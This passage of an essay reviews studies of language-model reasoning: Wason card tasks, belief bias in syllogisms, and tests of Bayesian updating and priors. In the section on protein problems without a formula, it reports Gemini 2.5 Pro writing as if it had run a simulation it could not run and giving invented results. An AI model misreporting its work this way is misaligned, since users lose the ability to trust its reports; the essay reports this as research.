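Because Chinchilla often turned over the q card, Thorstad concludes that its behaviour roughly fits Oaksford and Chater's account. But the model also chose the not-p card instead of p, and in most conditions it made this error about as often as it wrongly chose q. Turning over not-p yields no information in the calculation above, however common p and q are. A model that guessed would pick q and not-p half the time each, so guessing explains the errors on abstract rules at least as well as a search for information does.

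Belief had a clearer influence in another of the preprint's experiments. Dasgupta and colleagues changed realistic rules to contradict expectations, for example by requiring a driving licence instead of a passport for a flight abroad. Chinchilla usually got the p card right, but it often chose the second card as if the rule still asked for a passport. It was answering a question about a different rule from the one in the prompt. Oaksford and Chater's account doesn't justify that, although a charitable reader might suspect a typing error in the rule.

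### Five examples, not five rounds of training

Dasgupta and colleagues put up to five solved examples in Chinchilla's prompt and left the model itself unchanged. Thorstad mistakenly describes this as "five rounds of pretraining" in which the researchers rewarded the model for logical answers, and he cites it as evidence that Chinchilla could understand the logical reading of the task. The researchers call their method "few-shot training", which may have caused the misunderstanding.

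The correction strengthens part of his argument. If a few examples in the prompt are enough to make a model reason logically, it probably already had most of the ability. On the easiest task, Chinchilla had to complete statements such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then…". After five examples about invented things, its accuracy was close to perfect whether or not the right answer was believable.

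On the card task, however, examples helped mainly with realistic rules. Accuracy on arbitrary and made-up rules stayed low whichever kind of example the prompt contained. Thorstad most needs evidence of an unused logical ability on these rules, because they are closest to Wason's original puzzle.

### Where models and people differ

The published version of the study, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), added human participants and more models. Its main comparison covered Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5. An initial 625 people each answered one simple comparison, one syllogism and one card problem. Another 360 people answered only card problems and were offered a 50p bonus for a correct answer.

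On the simple comparisons, people and models were both accurate, and believability did not significantly affect accuracy. On the card task, people did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules, and even they did not beat it on the arbitrary ones. The large models were generally more accurate than people, and two of them beat chance on the arbitrary rules too.

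Models and people also made different errors. People most often chose p and q, which is the best pair under Oaksford and Chater's account, though they also quite often chose both cards from one half of the rule, such as p and not-p. Models made these errors less often, but more often paired not-p with q or not-q. This weakens the argument that models and people converged on the same good solution, at least for this task. The difference is somewhat uncertain, because Lampinen and colleagues adjusted each answer's score for how likely the model was to give it in a neutral context, and without that adjustment some models' errors looked more human.

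Both groups did better on realistic rules, but this is weak evidence that familiar content improves their logic. Many of these rules state a duty, such as that drinkers must be over 21. Someone checking that rule wants to catch violators, not to learn whether drinking and age are related in general, so Oaksford and Chater's account can explain the improvement as a change of goal.

### Newer models and the card task

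In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 80 rules that expressed an obligation or prohibition and 80 arbitrary rules. Three of the four reasoning models solved at least 97.5% of the problems about obligations and prohibitions, but the four solved only 40% to 70% of those about arbitrary rules. The scores on arbitrary rules are far better than most people's, but much worse than one would expect from a model that had fully mastered the logic.

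On arbitrary rules with an affirmative second half, the four reasoning models chose not-q in 75% to 95% of cases and q in 5% to 27.5%. By contrast, all five models without a reasoning mode chose q more often than not-q, as people do. For example, Gemma 3 27B chose q in 70% of cases and not-q in 5%.

The reasoning models' choices could still fit Oaksford and Chater's account if the models treated p and q as common, except when they chose not-p. On rules without negation, they did so in 10% to 40% of cases, more often than they chose q, and this makes no sense either as logic or as a search for information.

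Abe and colleagues attribute many of the errors to matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards named in the rule and overlook the word "not". If the rule is "If a card has an ace, then it does not have a two", the ace and the two are the logically correct choice, and people often choose them. Both matching and a search for information predict this. Most cards are not twos, so turning over a card that isn't a two reveals almost nothing, while turning over the two gives 0.05 bits of information in the earlier example. It is therefore hard to use negated rules to tell these explanations apart.

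Varying how often p and q appear could show whether a model is maximising information, following logic or matching words. Neither Abe and colleagues nor the two earlier studies did this with models. An experimenter could keep the rule and the four cards fixed, and tell the model that p and q each appear on 10% of the cards in one condition and on 50% in another. A model that maximised information would choose q at 10% and not-q at 50%. A model that followed logic would choose not-q both times, and one that matched words would choose q both times. The experimenter would also have to tell the model whether the aim was to find violations among these four cards or to learn about the whole deck.

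### Believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Lampinen and colleagues give this example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. People often call this argument valid, but they are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". Both versions are invalid because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students.

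In belief bias, people judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusions were believable. The language model Chinchilla behaved similarly when Dasgupta and colleagues asked it whether arguments were valid. But when they asked it to choose the right conclusion from all the possible conclusions, it was correct 70% to 80% of the time, where guessing would have been correct 8% of the time, and believability made little difference. So Chinchilla could do much of the logic, but this ability did not show in its judgments of complete arguments.

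Defenders reply that outside logic classes, people usually use arguments to decide what to believe. Suppose two arguments each multiply the odds of their conclusion by four. A conclusion that already seemed 80% likely rises to 94%, while one that seemed 10% likely rises only to 31%. Accepting the first conclusion and rejecting the second is then reasonable, even though the arguments are equally strong.

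But this defends a judgment about the conclusion, not about the argument. Thorstad also mentions the philosopher Ernest Adams's probabilistic notion of validity, on which an argument is valid if every assignment of probabilities that makes the premises sufficiently certain does the same for the conclusion. Some arguments that are valid in classical logic are invalid by this definition. For example, "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly" doesn't support "If Tweety is a bird and is one second old, Tweety can fly". But because the definition covers every assignment, an argument's validity doesn't depend on what the reasoner believes. Both arguments about students fail Adams's test, so adopting it would not excuse someone who accepts only one of them.

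Beliefs can still help someone who finds the logic difficult, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. In the second argument, the premise that some people who read are professors is true, so anyone who knows that no students are professors can correctly conclude that the argument is invalid. A true conclusion is much weaker evidence of validity, because bad arguments often have true conclusions. This defence therefore works best for rejecting unbelievable conclusions, whereas the main error in both people and models is accepting believable ones.

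### When the prompt asks only about validity

If the defence is that models interpret the question as one about belief, a clear instruction should remove the effect. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) told ten open-weight models to answer "valid" if the conclusion logically followed from the premises and "invalid" otherwise. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it got the following shares right:

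| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The models did 39.1 points better on valid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 30.5 points better on invalid arguments when it was unbelievable. The average of these two effects was 34.8 points, and the effect ranged from 6 to 42 points across the ten models. Because the instruction specified the standard for judging the arguments, a different reading of the task is no longer a convincing excuse for this effect.

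Limited computation is a better explanation. When the same models wrote out their reasoning first, the effect fell to between −1 and 15 points. A model that has to answer in one word may do best to rely partly on how believable the conclusion is, as a rough cue to validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models learn this cue because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so models rarely see valid arguments for false conclusions. If so, this is another case of models learning reasonably from examples that differ from those in the test.

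They also found signs of this cue inside the models. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between arguments a model classified as valid and invalid, and between statements it classified as true and false. The two differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity while it judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid". Shifting Qwen2.5-32B's activity towards the pattern specific to judging validity cut the effect of belief from 34.8 to 7.2 points. These results support the claim that the models confuse truth with validity, since a model that deliberately used truth as evidence about validity would be less likely to represent the two so similarly.

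A still more explicit instruction doesn't always work. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to ignore the meaning, realism and plausibility of the statements and to reason step by step. The models often still wrote logical-sounding reasoning that led to the more plausible answer.

The best models can avoid the problem. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-20B answered at least 99% correctly, and their accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points between syllogisms where logic and believability agreed and those where they conflicted.

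Some of the large differences that Poddar and colleagues report have another explanation. Llama 3.2 3B had a difference of 46.9 points, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had one of 28.0. But the researchers labelled all conclusions with made-up words "unbelievable", so, judging from their figures, 64 of the 82 problems in which logic and belief agreed were invalid arguments with "unbelievable" conclusions. A model that rejected every argument would get 78% of those 82 problems right and only 26% of the others, a difference of 52 points, without considering believability. The Qwen model accepted only 42.8% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. Those acceptance rates alone would produce a difference of about 30 points, so its score is no evidence of belief bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid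 only with invalid.

### Too logical for everyday questions

Researchers now also give models higher scores for ignoring content. A recent competition on syllogisms, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the effect of believability. The penalty is appropriate when the question is about validity, but people often use "follows" in a looser sense.

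*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested inferences on which logic and ordinary usage disagree. In classical logic, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "If 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, but few people would accept this inference. Conversely, people who hear that they may have cake or fruit conclude that they may have cake, although this doesn't follow in standard formal systems.

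The four reasoning models followed the formal rule in nearly every case like the one about the blue car. When asked to think step by step, some models without a reasoning mode were closer to everyday usage than reasoning models built from the same base model. Training for reasoning therefore seems to have encouraged the formal reading, whereas Thorstad's defence of Chinchilla assumes the opposite default. However, Ozeki and colleagues assigned the everyday answers by type of inference instead of asking a sample of people.

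They also told the models which standard to use. Asking for formal logic moved the answers strongly towards the formal ones, but asking for common sense and relevance had less effect. Even then, the two gpt-oss models agreed with the formal answer about as often as with the everyday one. Giving a formal answer to a user who asked for an everyday judgment is arguably as much an error as letting believability affect a judgment of validity.

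## Whether models update beliefs as Bayes' rule requires

If models' errors come from a reasonable use of prior knowledge, models should also change their beliefs by about the right amount when they receive new evidence. Researchers test this by checking whether a model's probabilities are coherent, how far its posterior is from the exact one, and how much its mistakes worsen later decisions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) applies all three tests to models ranging from Qwen2.5-32B (2024) to Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 (2026).

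### Bets that are certain to lose

The classic test of coherence uses bets. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. If they give one candidate in a two-person election a 60% chance of winning and the other a 50% chance, they would pay a total of $1.10 for a ticket on each. Only one ticket can pay out, so they lose 10 cents whoever wins. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, a bookmaker could guarantee them a loss by buying the tickets from them instead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it exists only if the stated probabilities break the laws of probability.

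Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of future events and tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- A more demanding claim can't be more probable than a less demanding one.
- Two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability.

In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When the earlier answers were in the same conversation, the share of scenarios with a violation fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini 2.5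 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The failure rate across conversations is high partly because the test was strict. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, as a failure, and a model's answers vary from run to run. A model that answered 10% half the time and 20% the other half would fail half the time even if asked the same question twice. Some paired questions also differed in meaning. One pair asked whether Tesla would remove Elon Musk as chief executive and whether he would still hold the job on a later date. He could resign, so the two probabilities may correctly add up to less than 100%.

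Coherent answers within a conversation also show only that a model can apply the rule that probabilities add up to 100%, not that it has a stable prior. After giving an event a 35% chance, a model can subtract from 100 to get a 65% chance that it won't happen, and it would have been just as coherent if it had started from 12%. Anyone who defends a model's answers as a use of prior knowledge needs to show that the model has a prior that stays the same across conversations.

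*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that earlier models often broke the laws of probability in the same systematic ways as people. But it proposed that implicit Bayesian inference could explain the pattern, so incoherent answers alone don't show how a model reached them.

### Distance from the exact posterior

To measure errors in updating, researchers need problems for which Bayes' rule gives a definite answer. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins, so that knowledge of real proteins would not help. The prompt gives the possible types of protein, the prior probability of each, and how their properties vary. The model chooses experiments, sees the results, and states how probable each type is.

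In one small example, four types were equally likely at first. A measurement then practically ruled out two of them, and was about 29 times as likely for a type called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B gave these posteriors:

| Type | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
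| Each of the other two | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without reasoning, the model identified the most likely type but gave odds of only 1.8 to 1 in its favour instead of 29 to 1. To summarise such errors in one number, Filbry and colleagues used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = sum over all types of p × ln(p / m)

In this formula, p is the exact probability of a type and m is the probability the model gives it. The distance is 0 when the two match. For the answer without reasoning, it is 0.967 × ln(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033/0.357), or about 0.32. The distance is largest when the model gives a probability near 0 to a type that is still likely.

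In the main test, which had eight types and up to six experiments, all five models tested without reasoning were far from the exact posterior after only a few results. The stronger ones often picked the right type but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did little better than guessing. In reasoning mode, recent models nearly matched the exact posterior, however many results they had seen. Their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors or unfinished calculations. They also tended to keep checking correct answers at great length.

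Filbry and colleagues used a game of Twenty Questions to test whether a model's judgments were consistent with each other. They compared its judgment of how well each animal fitted all the answers so far with a posterior calculated from its judgments about one question at a time. For example, if a model judges that an otter would probably get a "yes" to both "Does it swim?" and "Does it have fur?", it should not give otters a low probability after two yeses. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

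### When there is no formula

In a harder version of the protein problems, the properties depend on one another in such a way that no formula gives the exact posterior. The practical solution is to simulate a large number of random proteins and count how often each type produces the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method in its reasoning, but it had no way to run a program. It wrote as if it had run the simulation and reported invented results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations that wrongly ruled out two types. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the reference answer:

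| Type | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

Not every model invents a simulation. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

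### What the errors cost later

A bad posterior can lead to bad decisions later. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so if a reasoner gives Luminase a probability of 0, it stays at 0 whatever the next experiment shows. Starting from the reference figure of 16.2%, a result that favoured Luminase by 1,000 to 1 would raise its probability to more than 99%.

Filbry and colleagues measured this loss by running the same searches with an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. By the end, the models without reasoning gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal reasoner did, both in the simple protein worlds and in Twenty Questions. Reasoning mode narrowed the gap, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner on the simple protein problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code matched it on the hard protein problems.

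Filbry and colleagues found that recent models in reasoning mode played a whole animal-guessing game about as well on their own as a system called BED-LLM did. In BED-LLM, the model estimates only how likely a "yes" would be for one animal and one question, and ordinary software does the other calculations, including the belief updates. Some developers had assumed that models couldn't be trusted with these updates.

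### Better answers from worse updating

Exact Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' posteriors with those implied by the models' own priors and their own estimates of how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. They call the difference the information processing gap. The models' updates were nearly Bayesian with some ways of asking, but with others the models seemed to use a learned heuristic, which often led to better performance on the task than exact calculation did.

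This can happen when the inputs to the calculation are wrong. In the earlier factory example, the warning light was four times as likely to come on in a faulty machine, which made a fault 31% likely. A model that estimated the light was 20 times as likely to come on in a faulty machine would calculate 69%. If it instead answered 35% without calculating, its answer would contradict its own estimates but be much closer to the correct 31%.

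Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. This partly supports the defenders, since a model's direct answer may draw on useful knowledge that its stated probabilities leave out. It also means a model's stated probabilities are a poor guide to the knowledge behind its answers.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule, so models may follow the rule more closely as they improve.

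### Learning from coin flips

Coin flips provide simpler evidence. If every rate of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, then after h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the next flip is heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

Seven heads in ten flips therefore imply a probability of 8/12, or 67%. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed heads had little effect on models without fine-tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Example flips had more effect: three improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's probability of heads.

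Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to poor priors, but their results suggest that the updating was faulty too. In one experiment, the coin's probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through 100 flips. Bayes' rule fitted the models' predictions best when each new flip multiplied the weight of everything before it by a factor between 0.31 and 0.91, depending on the model. At 0.31, the latest flip eventually counts for 69% of the total weight. Even at 0.91, the model behaves as if it had seen only about 11 flips.

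Some forgetting is sensible when a coin can change, but letting the latest flip outweigh all the earlier ones combined is hard to justify. Forgetting also removes the influence of the prior. The discount factor for the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.47, which leaves the prior with about 2% of its original weight after five flips. A poor prior therefore can't explain that model's errors after 50 flips.

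*BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips one at a time and asked them to predict the next one. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often gave heads a probability near 0% or 100%, even though the coins landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. *BayesBench* treats this as overconfidence. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" gives the most correct predictions. A model that did so would look overconfident on this test even if it had estimated the coin's bias perfectly. Asking for the percentage of heads in the next 1,000 flips would separate the model's estimate from its way of choosing an answer.

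### Evidence that a model generates for itself

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduces a test that doesn't require knowing a model's prior. In its example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. The simulated patients contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for the next patient. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

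Suppose a Bayesian reasoner has seen five of eight patients recover and, by the formula for coins, gives the next patient a 6/10 chance. One more recovery would raise the estimate to 7/11, and one more failure would lower it to 6/11. Since the reasoner expects a recovery 60% of the time, the average is:

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The models tested were Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old. Given 50 coin flips, most of them passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from the prompt in a Bayesian way.

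The failures on long sequences are the weakest evidence, because small lapses accumulate. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a model that always predicted 50% would pass. So would a model that forgot old flips as Gupta and colleagues describe, since its upward and downward changes would still cancel out on average.

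*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extended the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having models generate a series of answers to the same question. The calculated probabilities drifted during the early answers, although the models had received no new information. The problem therefore also occurs outside artificial coin-flipping tasks.

### Using a base rate and condemning it

A model can also use a base rate itself and then criticise someone else for doing so. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reported this pattern in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using an experiment that psychologists had run on people in 2019. In the experiment, a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The models judged the man more likely to be the pilot, and they updated in the right direction when they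 were told which of the two had spoken to air traffic control.

After some unrelated questions, the models read that another man and woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just Person X's judgment was, each on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were 3 or 4.

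But Person X may have been wrong by the models' own standards. In a separate experiment, the same models almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If only doctors perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certain to be doctors, and the base rates no longer matter. Even if doctors were only 100 times as likely as anyone else to perform surgery, the man's probability of being a doctor would rise from 60% to 99.3%, and the woman's from 30% to 97.7%. The man would then be more likely to be a doctor, but only slightly.

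This could justify a low rating for accuracy, but hardly the lowest possible rating for fairness. The case for calling the models inconsistent is stronger for other jobs. In a preliminary study, Person X thought that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done so. People who aren't butchers also carve pigs, so the base rates still matter, yet both models again rated Person X poorly. The models may have treated Person X as prejudiced, an explanation Vitali and Banaji consider, but a prejudiced person's claim can still be accurate.

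### Recovering a prior by repeated prompting

These experiments don't show which priors a model uses when nobody supplies any. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, for example, they picked a random age between 1 and 80, presented it as the age of another man, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each.

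The method works because averaging a Bayesian reasoner's posteriors over all the evidence that the reasoner expects to see gives back the prior:

sum over all d of P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

Here h is the lifespan and d is the current age. Once the answers in a chain follow the prior, later answers do too, and after enough steps the starting age no longer affects them. The last answers of many chains are therefore a sample from the prior, if the model updates as Bayes' rule requires. This condition is closely related to the property that GPT-4 sometimes violated in Falck and colleagues' experiments.

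The method also assumes that the model samples its answers from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines what happens when a model gives one fixed answer instead. This matters for the coin version of the experiment, in which Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 ten flips, asked it to estimate the coin's rate of heads, and used that estimate to generate the next ten. As this was repeated, the estimates gathered near 0% and 100%, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as GPT-4's prior.

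The same pattern would appear if GPT-4's estimate were only the share of heads in the flips it had just been shown. Eventually a chain would produce ten heads or ten tails by chance, the estimate would be 100% or 0%, and every later flip would come out the same way. This simpler explanation is at least as plausible, because a belief that most coins are extremely unfair would be a strange prior.

### Recovering a prior from uninformative questions

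Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, work backwards from the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. They use Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form, in which multiplying odds becomes adding:

log-odds of the answers = prior log-odds + evidence in the prompt + noise

If the prompts contain no evidence for any answer, the prior is essentially the average of the observed log-odds. To test the method, Cheng and colleagues asked small models to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". They used random strings that didn't encode any text, so they gave the models no reason to prefer any of the 26 possible shifts. This avoids the problem with Lin and Ng's "N/A" sentences, which still contained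 informative words.

None of the models treated the shifts as equally likely. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. A preference for common ciphers would be a reasonable prior if it matched the ciphers people use. But a model might also favour a number because it often writes it, whatever the question. Replacing the numbers with arbitrary labels could help distinguish this habit from a belief about ciphers. Cheng and colleagues describe the prior as a summary of behaviour and don't claim that the model stores it.

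They also applied the method to questions about people that lacked the information needed to answer them. The usual score for these questions combines how often a model answers "unknown" with how far its other answers favour the stereotype. Suppose one model answers "unknown" 10% of the time, gives the stereotyped answer 50% of the time and gives the opposite answer 40% of the time, while another's figures are 80%, 15% and 5%. Both get the same score because each favours the stereotype by ten percentage points, but the first makes unsupported guesses far more often. The recovered distributions show this difference. However, they are not quite priors about the world, because they assign a probability to "unknown", which can't be a fact about a person.

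### Stated priors and everyday answers

In the protein problems, the prompt states the prior and the information needed to calculate the probability of each result. Success shows that a model can do the calculation, but not that its own priors are sensible. In Twenty Questions, the model must judge which animals swim, but the set-up gives every animal the same prior. When someone asks whether a headache is serious, the model must estimate both the base rates of the possible causes and the strength of the evidence.

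Recent models can calculate with Bayes' rule, so inability is unlikely to be the reason if one neglects a base rate in an everyday answer. It may just not apply the rule. In Vitali and Banaji's experiment with the doctor and the nurse, Claude gave a posterior of exactly 100% in all 210 sessions in which it had first estimated how many nurses perform surgery. When it made that estimate last, its median posterior was 95%. Stating the relevant probability first seems to have changed how Claude used it.

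A model's stated prior may not be the one that affects its answers, so asking the model for its prior is not enough. *BASIL* (2025), which measures how far models depart from Bayes' rule under social pressure, starts from their stated priors but doesn't assume these match anything inside the models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' decisions fit their stated probabilities. *AutoElicit* (2024) infers the prior a model seems to use when predicting from data in the prompt, and compares it with the model's stated prior.

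One objection to inferring a prior from a model's answers is that some prior fits almost any behaviour. The objection doesn't hold if the prior also predicts answers that were not used to infer it. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. They predicted GPT-4's judgments about new data using the prior recovered from GPT-4 and, for comparison, a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch the gene on, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with the uniform prior. For proteins that switch it off, the recovered prior did slightly worse, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.26. In both cases, the recovered prior's predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgments.

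Everyday questions would be a more relevant test. Researchers could infer a model's prior about, for example, how long a common repair takes, then ask about a particular repair and mention one piece of evidence of known strength. If the model uses that prior to answer, the prior should predict how far the evidence shifts its estimate, even when the question doesn't mention probability.
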